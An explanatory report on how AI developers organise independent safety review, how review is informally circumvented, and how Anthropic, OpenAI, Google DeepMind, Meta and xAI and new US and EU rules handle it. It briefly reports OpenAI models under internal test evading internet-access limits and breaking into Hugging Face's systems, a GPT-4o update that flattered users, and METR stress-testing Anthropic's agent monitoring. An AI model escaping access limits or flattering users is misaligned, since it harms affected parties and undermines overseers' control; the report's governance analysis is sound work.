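# Independent safety review at AI developers: how it is organised, how it is bypassed, and how to make it robust

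## What a safety review is and what makes it independent

A safety review is a formal check of whether an AI model, or a decision about one, meets the safety rules of the company that trained it. In this report, "developers" are companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangers the company tests for, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and the precautions it will take at each level of danger.

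A safety review is independent to the extent that the people under review cannot steer its findings. Developers do most of this reviewing themselves, which creates a conflict of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company competing on speed and market position also judges when its own product is too risky to release. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that when a developer has promised to pause development if safeguards fall short, a pause would cost so much that the staff involved have strong reasons to find the safeguards adequate, and may end up treating the assessment as a formality.

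### One model from training to release

Before a developer trains a model, its engineers choose the training data and the amount of computing power, and a reviewer could already ask whether the plan is safe. In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), Apollo Research proposed audits at this point. During training, the engineers save snapshots of the model and test them for dangerous abilities. As Schuett notes, the people who run these tests often built the model and want to release it, and they may play down a worrying result without quite meaning to.

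The next stage is internal use, when employees write code and run experiments with Heron, perhaps weeks before any customer has access. Harm can already happen at this stage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models under internal test in 2026 got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) had found that external checks mostly left out internal use.

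The developer can set a release gate, a point that Heron may not pass without a recorded approval, before internal use and again before public release. Review continues after release because users find new ways to misuse the model and engineers keep changing it. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major releases, so a yearly review would be in time for about one release in three.

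At any of these points a reviewer can look at different things. Gomez and colleagues sort them into three levels:

- The model: whether Heron can help a novice make a pathogen, and whether the filters on its answers hold up under attack.
- The systems around it: who can reach the unreleased Heron, whether the logs capture what it does, whether anybody responds to an alarm.
- The decision process: who approved the release, on what evidence, and whether anyone had the power to refuse.

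They judged, but did not measure, that findings about the model cost the most and become outdated fastest, because attackers keep inventing new methods, and that findings about the decision process stay valid longest. A good result at one level is also weak evidence about the others. For example, Heron could pass every test of its behaviour and still be stolen by someone who copies the file that contains it.

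### Who does the checking

People use "review" for at least five activities, which differ in who does the work and who hears the result.

| Activity | Who does it | Question about Heron | Who gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer's engineers and safety researchers | Can it do this dangerous thing? | Their managers |
| Oversight | Risk managers or a safety committee | Are the teams keeping the danger within the rules? | Senior management, sometimes the board |
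| Internal audit | A company unit outside the management chain | Do the testing and the oversight work? | The board |
| External review | An outside organisation, by agreement | Whatever the agreement covers | The developer, and the public if the agreement allows |
| Government inspection | Officials with legal powers | Does the developer obey the law? | The state |

"Internal audit" can loosely mean any check that a company's own staff carry out. In the strict sense, which Schuett takes from corporate governance, it is a unit that reports directly to the board and judges whether risk management works. Only the strict sense requires any independence from management, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

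External review ranges from a few days of testing through a remote connection to months of work inside the developer's offices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, treats outside assessment as a supplement to internal teams. Those teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards suffice, and outsiders may confirm the results "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), which leaves the choice to the developer. The most extensive external review uses embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access much like an employee's. The first trial was in March 2026, when one staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves).

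Inspectors of banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses also work on site, but they have legal authority. A government institute that tests a model at the developer's invitation is doing external review, despite being a government body. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or move fast enough to do most of the auditing, and propose that governments set standards and supervise private auditors instead.

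### The three lines model

Large companies, especially banks, commonly divide these duties using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets standards for internal auditing, maintains the model. In the IIA's version, management is responsible for the first two lines and internal audit for the third, and all three work at the same time.

The research lead who trains Heron is in the first line, and both takes the risk and has to manage it. The chief risk officer, in the second line, supplies expertise, monitors and challenges the research lead's work, and reports to management and the board on how dangerous Heron is. The chief audit executive, in the third line, makes no decisions about Heron but tells the board how far to trust the risk officer's report. In Schuett's example, the chief audit executive tells the board that the method for evaluating risks is flawed.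 Directors need this information because most of them work part-time and know mainly what the executives choose to tell them.

A safety team that signs off releases belongs to the second line of the IIA's Three Lines Model, even if its head has a direct line to the board. The IIA says such roles are "never fully independent from management" because their advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions. The chief audit executive is more independent because the board hires and fires this person, approves the audit plan and meets the auditor without managers in the room. But a chief audit executive who takes over some of the risk officer's work can no longer give independent assurance about that work. The IIA revised the model in July 2026 and repeated in its *Statements of Position* that such double roles need safeguards. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of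 Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure stayed the same.

Developers have their own arrangements, which may not match this scheme. The scheme is still a quick way to classify anyone who claims to be reviewing Heron, based on whether that person also helps to decide.

### The six parts of independence

To judge whether a reviewer is independent, readers need to know who appoints and pays the reviewer, who sets the scope of the review, who controls access, who may publish the findings, and who can dismiss the reviewer.

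A developer that chooses and pays its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, and Brundage and colleagues note that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They say payment should never depend on the result, but concede that this is not enough, because a reviewer may still hope for the next contract. Auditors in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A specialist AI auditor would struggle to stay below that threshold because there are so few frontier developers. Apollo Research, which works in this field, warned that auditors with so few customers have a clear incentive to flatter them, and suggested that regulators choose the auditor.

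If the developer sets the scope of a review too narrowly, even an honest reviewer can miss the most important risks. Restricting the reviewer's access has a similar effect and is harder to see from outside. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in on site at OpenAI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that reviewers be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company cannot pass a review by withholding information.

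Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive material before a report is published. The reviewer would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Dismissal includes cutting off a reviewer's access as well as ending the contract. A developer that can close a reviewer's account has leverage over what the reviewer writes, even if nobody mentions it.

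Strength in one part of independence does not make up for weakness in another. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who designed the tests in twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint testing exercises, and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access the tests required. Evaluators who controlled only the test design were at most partly independent. In a 2025 exercise, for instance, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new test tasks, but there is no record that it ran any model itself. The sample is small, and the evaluators often depended on funders and partner institutions, so the study is only indirect evidence about developers and their reviewers. But the mechanism looks the same, since anyone who can withhold what a reviewer needs for testing can influence the result.

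### Independence in fact and in appearance

All six powers concern a reviewer's position rather than their state of mind, and internal auditors have separate words for the two. The Chartered IIA, the British institute for internal auditors, quotes standards in which "independence" means that the audit unit is free from conditions that could bias its work, and "objectivity" means that the auditor has an unbiased attitude.

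External accountants define independence a little differently. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics*, the rulebook for chartered accountants in England and Wales, requires independence of mind, which means that no outside influence compromises the auditor's judgement. This report calls that independence in fact. The code also requires independence in appearance, which means that the auditor must avoid any tie so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude it had compromised the auditor's judgement.

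A reviewer can be independent in fact without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. A reviewer married to Heron's research lead might write a harsh report, but few people would believe it was harsh enough. Another reviewer, with no shares, friends or past employment at the company, might quietly soften a finding for fear of losing access. Nobody can inspect the second reviewer's motives, so professional rules concentrate on ties that outsiders can check. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* says that auditors at the US Government Accountability Office attest to their independence every two weeks. A clean declaration removes some grounds for doubt but cannot prove independence in fact.

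The accountants' code also sorts threats to independence into five kinds, all of which could plausibly arise in Heron's case. A reviewer may own shares in the developer (self-interest), may have designed the safeguard being tested (self-review), or may have defended the company in public (advocacy). A reviewer may also become too sympathetic through long acquaintance (familiarity) or timid for fear of dismissal (intimidation).

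### Informal circumvention

Informal circumvention means defeating the purpose of a review through favours, pressure, timing or unrecorded agreements, often without breaking a written rule. Familiarity and intimidation seldom leave a written record. A release gate is meant to ensure that someone with authority decides about Heron using accurate information. A private arrangement that leaves that person less well informed, while the paperwork looks complete, defeats this purpose even if nobody meant harm.

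Open rule-breaking is different. If a team ships Heron without the required approval, anyone who compares the approval log with the policy can see the gap. An override by an accountable executive is also different. The chief executive reads the bad finding, uses their authority to proceed, and signs the reasons. The decision may be reckless, but the review has served its purpose because the finding reached the person accountable for the decision. Ordinary cooperation leaves the reviewer better informed, as when an engineer explains how the logs work or corrects a factual mistake in a draft. Brundage and colleagues think companies should have a structured chance to make such corrections. In unclear cases, one test is whether both sides would be content to see the arrangement described in the report.

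Suppose the reviewer gets a bad result on Thursday, the day before the release meeting. The product lead, an old colleague, asks for the weekend to look into it. No rule sets a deadline for reporting results, so the reviewer agrees. The meeting approves Heron on Friday, and the result goes into the file on Monday. This is informal circumvention, because the result was kept out of the decision without anyone breaking a rule.

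The head of research overrides the review if the reviewer reports on Thursday and the head of research releases Heron anyway, in writing, under powers that the safety framework grants. It would be circumvention if the head of research had first talked the reviewer into calling the result "inconclusive".

In the third case, which is harder to judge, a reviewer tells the product team in advance which test Heron will probably fail. This is arguably just help, since the review is meant to make the model safer and an early warning gets the weakness repaired sooner. The worry is that the team can train the model to pass a test it knows about, so the test stops measuring anything. Apollo Research therefore suggested keeping some test sets secret from developers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent.

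Whether a reviewer's tip to the team is cooperation or circumvention depends on the test. Some tests check a requirement. If the developer must keep its agents' logs for ninety days and the team starts keeping them after a tip, the requirement has served its purpose, and the tip was ordinary cooperation. Tests of dangerous abilities mostly work as samples. Two hundred questions about pathogens stand in for the thousands that nobody had time to ask, and a team that teaches Heron to refuse those two hundred has improved the score and perhaps nothing else. In that case the tip is circumvention, even if well meant, unless the reviewer records it and then tests Heron with fresh questions. Telling the team that Heron is weak on pathogens does less damage than telling it which test is coming. A reviewer who also suggests the repair would be reviewing their own work in a retest, so somebody else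 should run it.

### Why reviewers cannot simply keep their distance

A good reviewer needs to know things a stranger would not, such as which log is incomplete or which safeguard the engineers themselves distrust. Company statements draw on deep access but lack credibility, as Brundage and colleagues observe, while outsiders may be credible without having that access. The IIA tells even internal auditors that "independence does not imply isolation" and expects them to have regular contact with managers.

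Reviewers need insiders' knowledge and goodwill, and either can compromise their independence. The people with that knowledge have worked at the developers, and many of the field's experts own shares in them. Reviewers need goodwill because a contract can oblige an engineer to answer questions, but hardly to raise what the reviewer failed to ask about. Relying on such favours gives a reviewer a reason to stay likeable. The pressure to please colleagues is stronger inside the company. Apollo Research expected internal auditors to show "anticipatory obedience", or to go easy on colleagues so as not to seem to slow them down, and Schuett warned that senior management can capture the audit unit. Brundage and colleagues conclude that internal audit alone cannot give the public credible assurance. This is compatible with Schuett's case for internal audit, since the auditor serves a board that would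 otherwise hear only from its executives.

Outside reviewers embedded in a developer learn more about its systems, but they also have more time to befriend its staff, which could bias their judgement. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments so that evaluators can learn the systems and follow changes. Most of the evidence on how much friendship biases reviewers comes from other industries. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer work only on a narrow technical part of the audit, under a lead auditor who has no direct financial stake in the company and is responsible for the conclusions.

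## Who reviews and who decides at the leading developers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, which are the starting point for finding out who could hold back a dangerous model. The companies differ greatly in how much they disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI name a person or committee for most steps of the decision, while xAI names almost nobody.

### How to map a review structure

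It helps to follow one bad result through the company. Suppose testers find that Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Six questions then show where the power lies:

1. Who writes the result up in a safety assessment?
2. Who challenges the draft?
3. Who approves the release?
4. Who can overrule that person?
5. What reaches the board, and does it arrive before the decision or after?
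6. Who outside this chain checks that it works?

Job titles are a poor guide to who decides. A committee that can only make recommendations cannot stop Heron's launch, however senior its members are, and a board that gets the report after the launch can do little except complain or replace people. Policies that don't name a decision-maker also leave this unclear. Google DeepMind, for example, leaves some decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which could mean a powerful committee or whichever staff happen to be at the meeting.

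The date of the document also matters. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A company can also reorganise its staff without changing its framework, as OpenAI did in 2026, so an account of who reviews and who decides has to draw on news reports as well as policies.

The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Index compares the published commitments of nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. FLI also asked each company how much of its framework was in operation. Google DeepMind said all of it was, Anthropic and Meta said most of it was, and OpenAI said the work was still in progress. xAI did not return the survey. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed these answers, so an account based on the frameworks mostly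 describes what the companies have promised to do.

### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company bases the main decisions on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report sets out the dangers its models pose and why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company will usually ask outsiders it trusts to do the same. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans for training or release can go ahead. Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree.

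The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal comments after the decision is made. The comments let directors see objections that the final report plays down. The Trust's members hold no shares in the company, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its managers and investors. But it is doubtful that either body can stop an ordinary decision. FLI examined version 3.2 and could not tell whether either had a veto, and the two later versions did not make this clear.

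The one exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, in which it may argue that its models add little danger because competitors' models pose much the same risk anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. A second approval makes sense here, since a company in a race could use the argument to justify releasing almost anything that a rival has already released. The weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may end up deciding whether the argument's role was "major" enough to need anyone else's approval.

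In the three lines model, the officer belongs to the second line but also shares in the decision. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and is among those who receive reports that colleagues have broken it. Outsiders know whom to hold responsible, but they should not count the officer as an independent challenger.

Anthropic also does not publish a Risk Report with every new model. If Heron is ready a month after the last report, the officer still has to approve the release, and the company publishes a separate analysis if Heron is significantly more capable than the models whose risks it has already analysed. But Anthropic sets out the sequence of draft, comments, approval and notice to the board only for Risk Reports. Employees can start using a model even before its release. If they start using a risky model between two reports, Anthropic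 assesses in the next one whether that decision was reasonable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that comes before internal use. It also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, but that review should not count as an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Anthropic has promised two checks on whether it follows the policy. It will "regularly" review its own implementation, though it does not say who will do this or how often. About once a year, it will also commission a third party to assess whether it kept its main procedural commitments. This outside check covers only procedure, so Anthropic would pass even if Heron's assessors had used a useless test, as long as colleagues had commented, the two executives had signed and the board had received its copy.

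In October 2024, Anthropic reported the results of an early self-check in its change log (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished a round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal. It also lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that short deadlines led to rushed work. The reasoning is plausible and the company was open about the lapses, but it was judging its own conduct, and it then relaxed the deadline it had missed.

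Employees provide a further check, because at least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report and could notice if the public version left out something important. Until July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance received the unredacted version. Anthropic restricted access because some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

The board has more control over the rules than over individual decisions, since it must approve every change to the policy after consulting the Trust. In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The trustees can speak publicly in at least one place, a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw useful veto points for the executives, the board and the Trust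 in version 3.0, but concluded that the policy still depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change the text at any time.

### OpenAI's formal chain

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework was still current when FLI stopped collecting evidence. According to FLI's summary, staff run automated tests on each covered model and compile a capabilities report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, reads the report and can conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper testing, for example by outside experts.

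If the model has crossed a threshold, staff compile a second report, on safeguards. It lists the ways severe harm could still occur and assesses how well each countermeasure works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends whether the safeguards are good enough for release. "OpenAI Leadership" can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives information about the process and the decisions, and may reverse a decision or order a different course.

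On paper this committee has more power than Anthropic's board has in an ordinary case, but how much harm it can prevent depends largely on when it receives information. OpenAI can withdraw a model from its own servers, as it did in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much, but it cannot undo an attack that a model has already carried out or recover a stolen model.

FLI wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would stop an executive under commercial pressure from approving Heron against expert advice, but it would also give the final decision to a committee whose members the public cannot identify. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted in April 2025 that OpenAI's framework did not name the members, though a spokesperson named the chair, Sandhini Agarwal, and said that the chair rotated every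 year. Rotation makes it harder for a chair to grow too close to the teams under review. However, a chair who expects to return to an ordinary job under the same managers has a reason not to upset them. A better first step might be to publish the group's membership and every case in which the leadership rejected its advice.

The board committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it in May 2024. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several managers responsible for safety and research, so they would have been overseeing their own work. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and board member, would chair it.

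In FLI's survey, OpenAI also said that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment, when many teams already had the model for normal use. FLI recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before deploying models internally. OpenAI told FLI that it was speeding up its work on these risks and already monitored its internal coding agents.

### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

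OpenAI changed the teams that contribute to this chain three times in 2026. Early in the year, it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, not to test models, so this change probably affected release decisions the least of the three.

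In July OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which drew on reporting by Wired, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

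The third change concerned the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. In an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two sides mostly disagree about the word "disbanded", since neither disputes that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams.

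Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should be part of building frontier models, with an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models, products and launches. If the safety staff first see Heron at the final check, the engineers have already chosen its training data and the marketing department has a launch date. TNW also argued for the new structure, saying that a central risk team can become a place where people who do not work closely with the models write warnings that get filed away. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

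Critics reply that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and safety, so when the two conflict, the argument happens inside one department and the board may never hear of it. Splitting up Preparedness also means that no single team sees all of a model's dangers together. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and working alone for days could worry a team that looked at both abilities, even if each specialist found the result in their own area tolerable. Outsiders also knew which team to ask under the old arrangement, but OpenAI had not named the new subject leads when TNW wrote its article.

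Chen's argument is strong for testers, who need to be near the engineers and involved early. It is much weaker for the people who challenge the testers' conclusions, because they gain little from sitting inside research and lose some of their freedom to object. A company could move the testers into research and keep the reviewers separate. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has done this, because it has not published the membership of its Safety Advisory Group. If most of the group's members now report to Glaese, the research side both writes the assessment and advises on it.

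The events of that summer do not settle the matter. The Hugging Face break-in came weeks before the split. In early August, after the split, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company called critical. Someone could therefore still slow a model's development for safety reasons. OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and people may have prepared it before the split.

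OpenAI's frequent reorganisations are themselves a problem, because staff who expect another one within the year may reasonably wonder whether a fight over a release is worth it. The company has had at least three heads of Preparedness since it set up the team in 2023. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, and about five months later it moved Scandinaro to a narrower job on self-improving AI.

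### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. According to FLI, the company promises to release a model only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable, but does not identify that function. Version 2.0 (2025) named three bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous ability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A reader of version 3.1 cannot tell which of them, if any, would decide about Heron.

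Google (2026) fills part of the gap by stating, in an update on its AI responsibility work, that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The update does not identify the forum's members or specify whether they can refuse a launch that senior executives want. FLI could not find a body able to halt a release independently of the executives, or a risk officer or board committee with this task. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and objects that the company relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. This matters for interpreting Google DeepMind's survey answer, because a framework is easier to implement in full when it assigns few duties to anyone in particular.

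The second version of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, also from April 2026, makes the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for carrying out risk assessments and writing the reports. The relevant research or product teams review the assessment of the remaining risk, and a mixed group of other reviewers joins them "as needed". The Chief AI Officer or the Director then asks for more tests, demands better safeguards or approves the release.

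The person who assesses Heron at Meta could therefore also approve it, under the supervision of an executive whose job is to build AI. FLI quote another passage that requires the Chief AI Officer to approve deployment, so the Director may not be able to act alone. But the Chief AI Officer is no more independent, and nobody in this chain has the job of objecting. Meta also has an "internal governance function" that periodically reviews how the company manages risk and whether product teams comply with the rules. This function could be a second line if it reports to managers or a third if it reports to the board, but FLI's account leaves this unclear. The board oversees compliance in general, but Meta does not say whether the board can stop a release.

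xAI discloses least. FLI worked from its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, the oldest of the five apart from OpenAI's. (The company's name has since changed: Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, call it SpaceXAI.) xAI ties deployment to scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers. But it does not say who decides on a release, and it adds that the expected benefits of a model may outweigh a risk that a benchmark has revealed. Somebody at xAI has to weigh those benefits against the risk, and the public does not know who. FLI also found no body that oversees the process.

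### Which developers disclose an internal audit function

None of the five developers discloses an internal audit function for safety that reports to the board. FLI compared their frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for AI, under which companies appoint someone such as a chief audit executive to assure the board that their risk processes are adequate. Anthropic came closest, with its yearly outside review of procedure. OpenAI promises regular third-party audits of the security controls around its more dangerous models, but not of its release decisions. FLI found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

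This result comes from FLI's reading of the frameworks. Its survey of the companies covered whistleblowing, external testing, internal deployment, and safety practices and teams, but had no heading for internal audit, so a company could have an internal audit unit without mentioning it. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are large listed companies, which normally employ internal auditors for their accounts, and some of these auditors may already look at AI. An outsider who cannot confirm that they do should still assume that the board hears about model safety mainly from the people who made the decision or advised on it.

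In the table, "undisclosed" means that neither the framework, as FLI describe it, nor any other document discussed above gives an answer.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2025 |
| Who drafts the assessment? | Internal experts | Preparedness team until July 2026; since then apparently subject leads under the head of safety | Undisclosed | Director of Alignment and Risk | Undisclosed |
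| Who challenges it? | Colleagues, usually also trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group; members undisclosed | Undisclosed for single releases | Research or product teams; other reviewers "as needed" | Undisclosed |
| Who approves? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "OpenAI Leadership" | Launch Review forum; members undisclosed | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Undisclosed |
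| Who can overrule? | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk is a major argument; otherwise undisclosed | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| What reaches the board? | Risk Report, decision and internal comments, normally after approval | Information on process and decisions; timing undisclosed | Undisclosed | General compliance oversight; details undisclosed | Undisclosed |
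| Is there internal audit of safety? | Undisclosed; has a self-review and a yearly outside check of procedure | Undisclosed; has outside audits of security | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; has a governance function with an unclear reporting line | Undisclosed |

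## What laws and public pledges require

No American law requires developers to let outsiders evaluate frontier models, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026. Two state laws require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. A European code calls for more, including something close to an internal audit unit. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire auditors.

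### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for companies whose revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Before releasing Heron, the company would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities, its limitations and the results of the safety assessments. It would have 15 days to tell the state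 about a serious incident, such as the theft of the model, or 24 hours if lives were in danger.

The Act regulates review mainly by making companies describe it. The company has to explain in its framework how it checks its risk assessments before a release, how it gets its own staff to follow the procedure, and how it uses third parties to assess dangers and safeguards. It then has to state in its report on Heron how far outside evaluators took part, and it could lawfully report that none did.

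California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a false statement about compliance. That maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers, so a single fine is unlikely to stop a launch. The law probably matters more because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which turns some of their promises into legal duties.

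It therefore matters which document a company files. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as its document for SB 53 and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The approval by two executives, the notice to the board and the yearly outside check all come from the voluntary policy. Unless the compliance framework repeats them, California probably could not fine Anthropic under SB 53 for skipping them.

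New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended, follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same $500 million threshold, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office for AI in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. It does not require developers to hire an outside reviewer either.

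### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic" risks, meaning dangers serious enough to affect society as a whole. A model is presumed to pose such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

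Commitment 8 of the safety chapter divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. A board committee oversees the risks, managers own them, and an executive such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors the managers. Someone such as a chief audit executive assures the board that the whole process works, with support from an internal audit function or an equivalent, and from external assurance "as appropriate". A company that makes these appointments can presume that it has met the requirement, but it may choose another arrangement and defend it.

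The Code adds that the executive who monitors risk should not also be responsible for research or product development. OpenAI has merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, so it would need someone else to monitor risk in order to fit this pattern.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The second exception is easier to abuse, because the company itself judges who has enough expertise and good enough security. But it must justify the absence of outsiders to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. If outsiders did take part, their reports go to the AI Office as far as confidentiality allows. The public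 may get only a summary of the developer's own report.

Developers that sign the Code commit to outside evaluation, with limited exceptions. Nobody has to sign, so NPR's description of outside evaluation in Europe as a recommendation is fair as a description of the Act. The Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and its enforcement powers date from August 2026. The Commission would fine a developer for breaching the Act, using the Code as a guide to what the Act requires.

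### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent audits and assessments of AI on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The article quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the bills, as saying that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". A third law, which Newsom signed a day later, does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026).

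Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1405, sets rules for anyone conducting a "covered AI audit". From 1 January 2029, the final text, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, bans unregistered auditors from selling or conducting these audits. Registered auditors may not review their own work or audit a company if they have a tie to it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

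People working on an audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped this ban. After finishing an audit of Heron, an auditor could therefore negotiate a job with its developer and start work within days.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the developer a report with the scope, the results and the evidence for them, suitable remedies, and any important gaps in evidence or access. It does not require anyone to publish the report. If Heron's developer refuses to hand over its logs, the auditor must record the refusal, but perhaps only in a document that goes to the developer. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general, after notice and a chance to correct the violation.

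A covered audit includes only an audit of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". A check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would qualify, because state law requires the developer to follow it. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system might not, because SB 53 does not specify how well such a system must work. Much of today's external review may therefore remain outside the registry.

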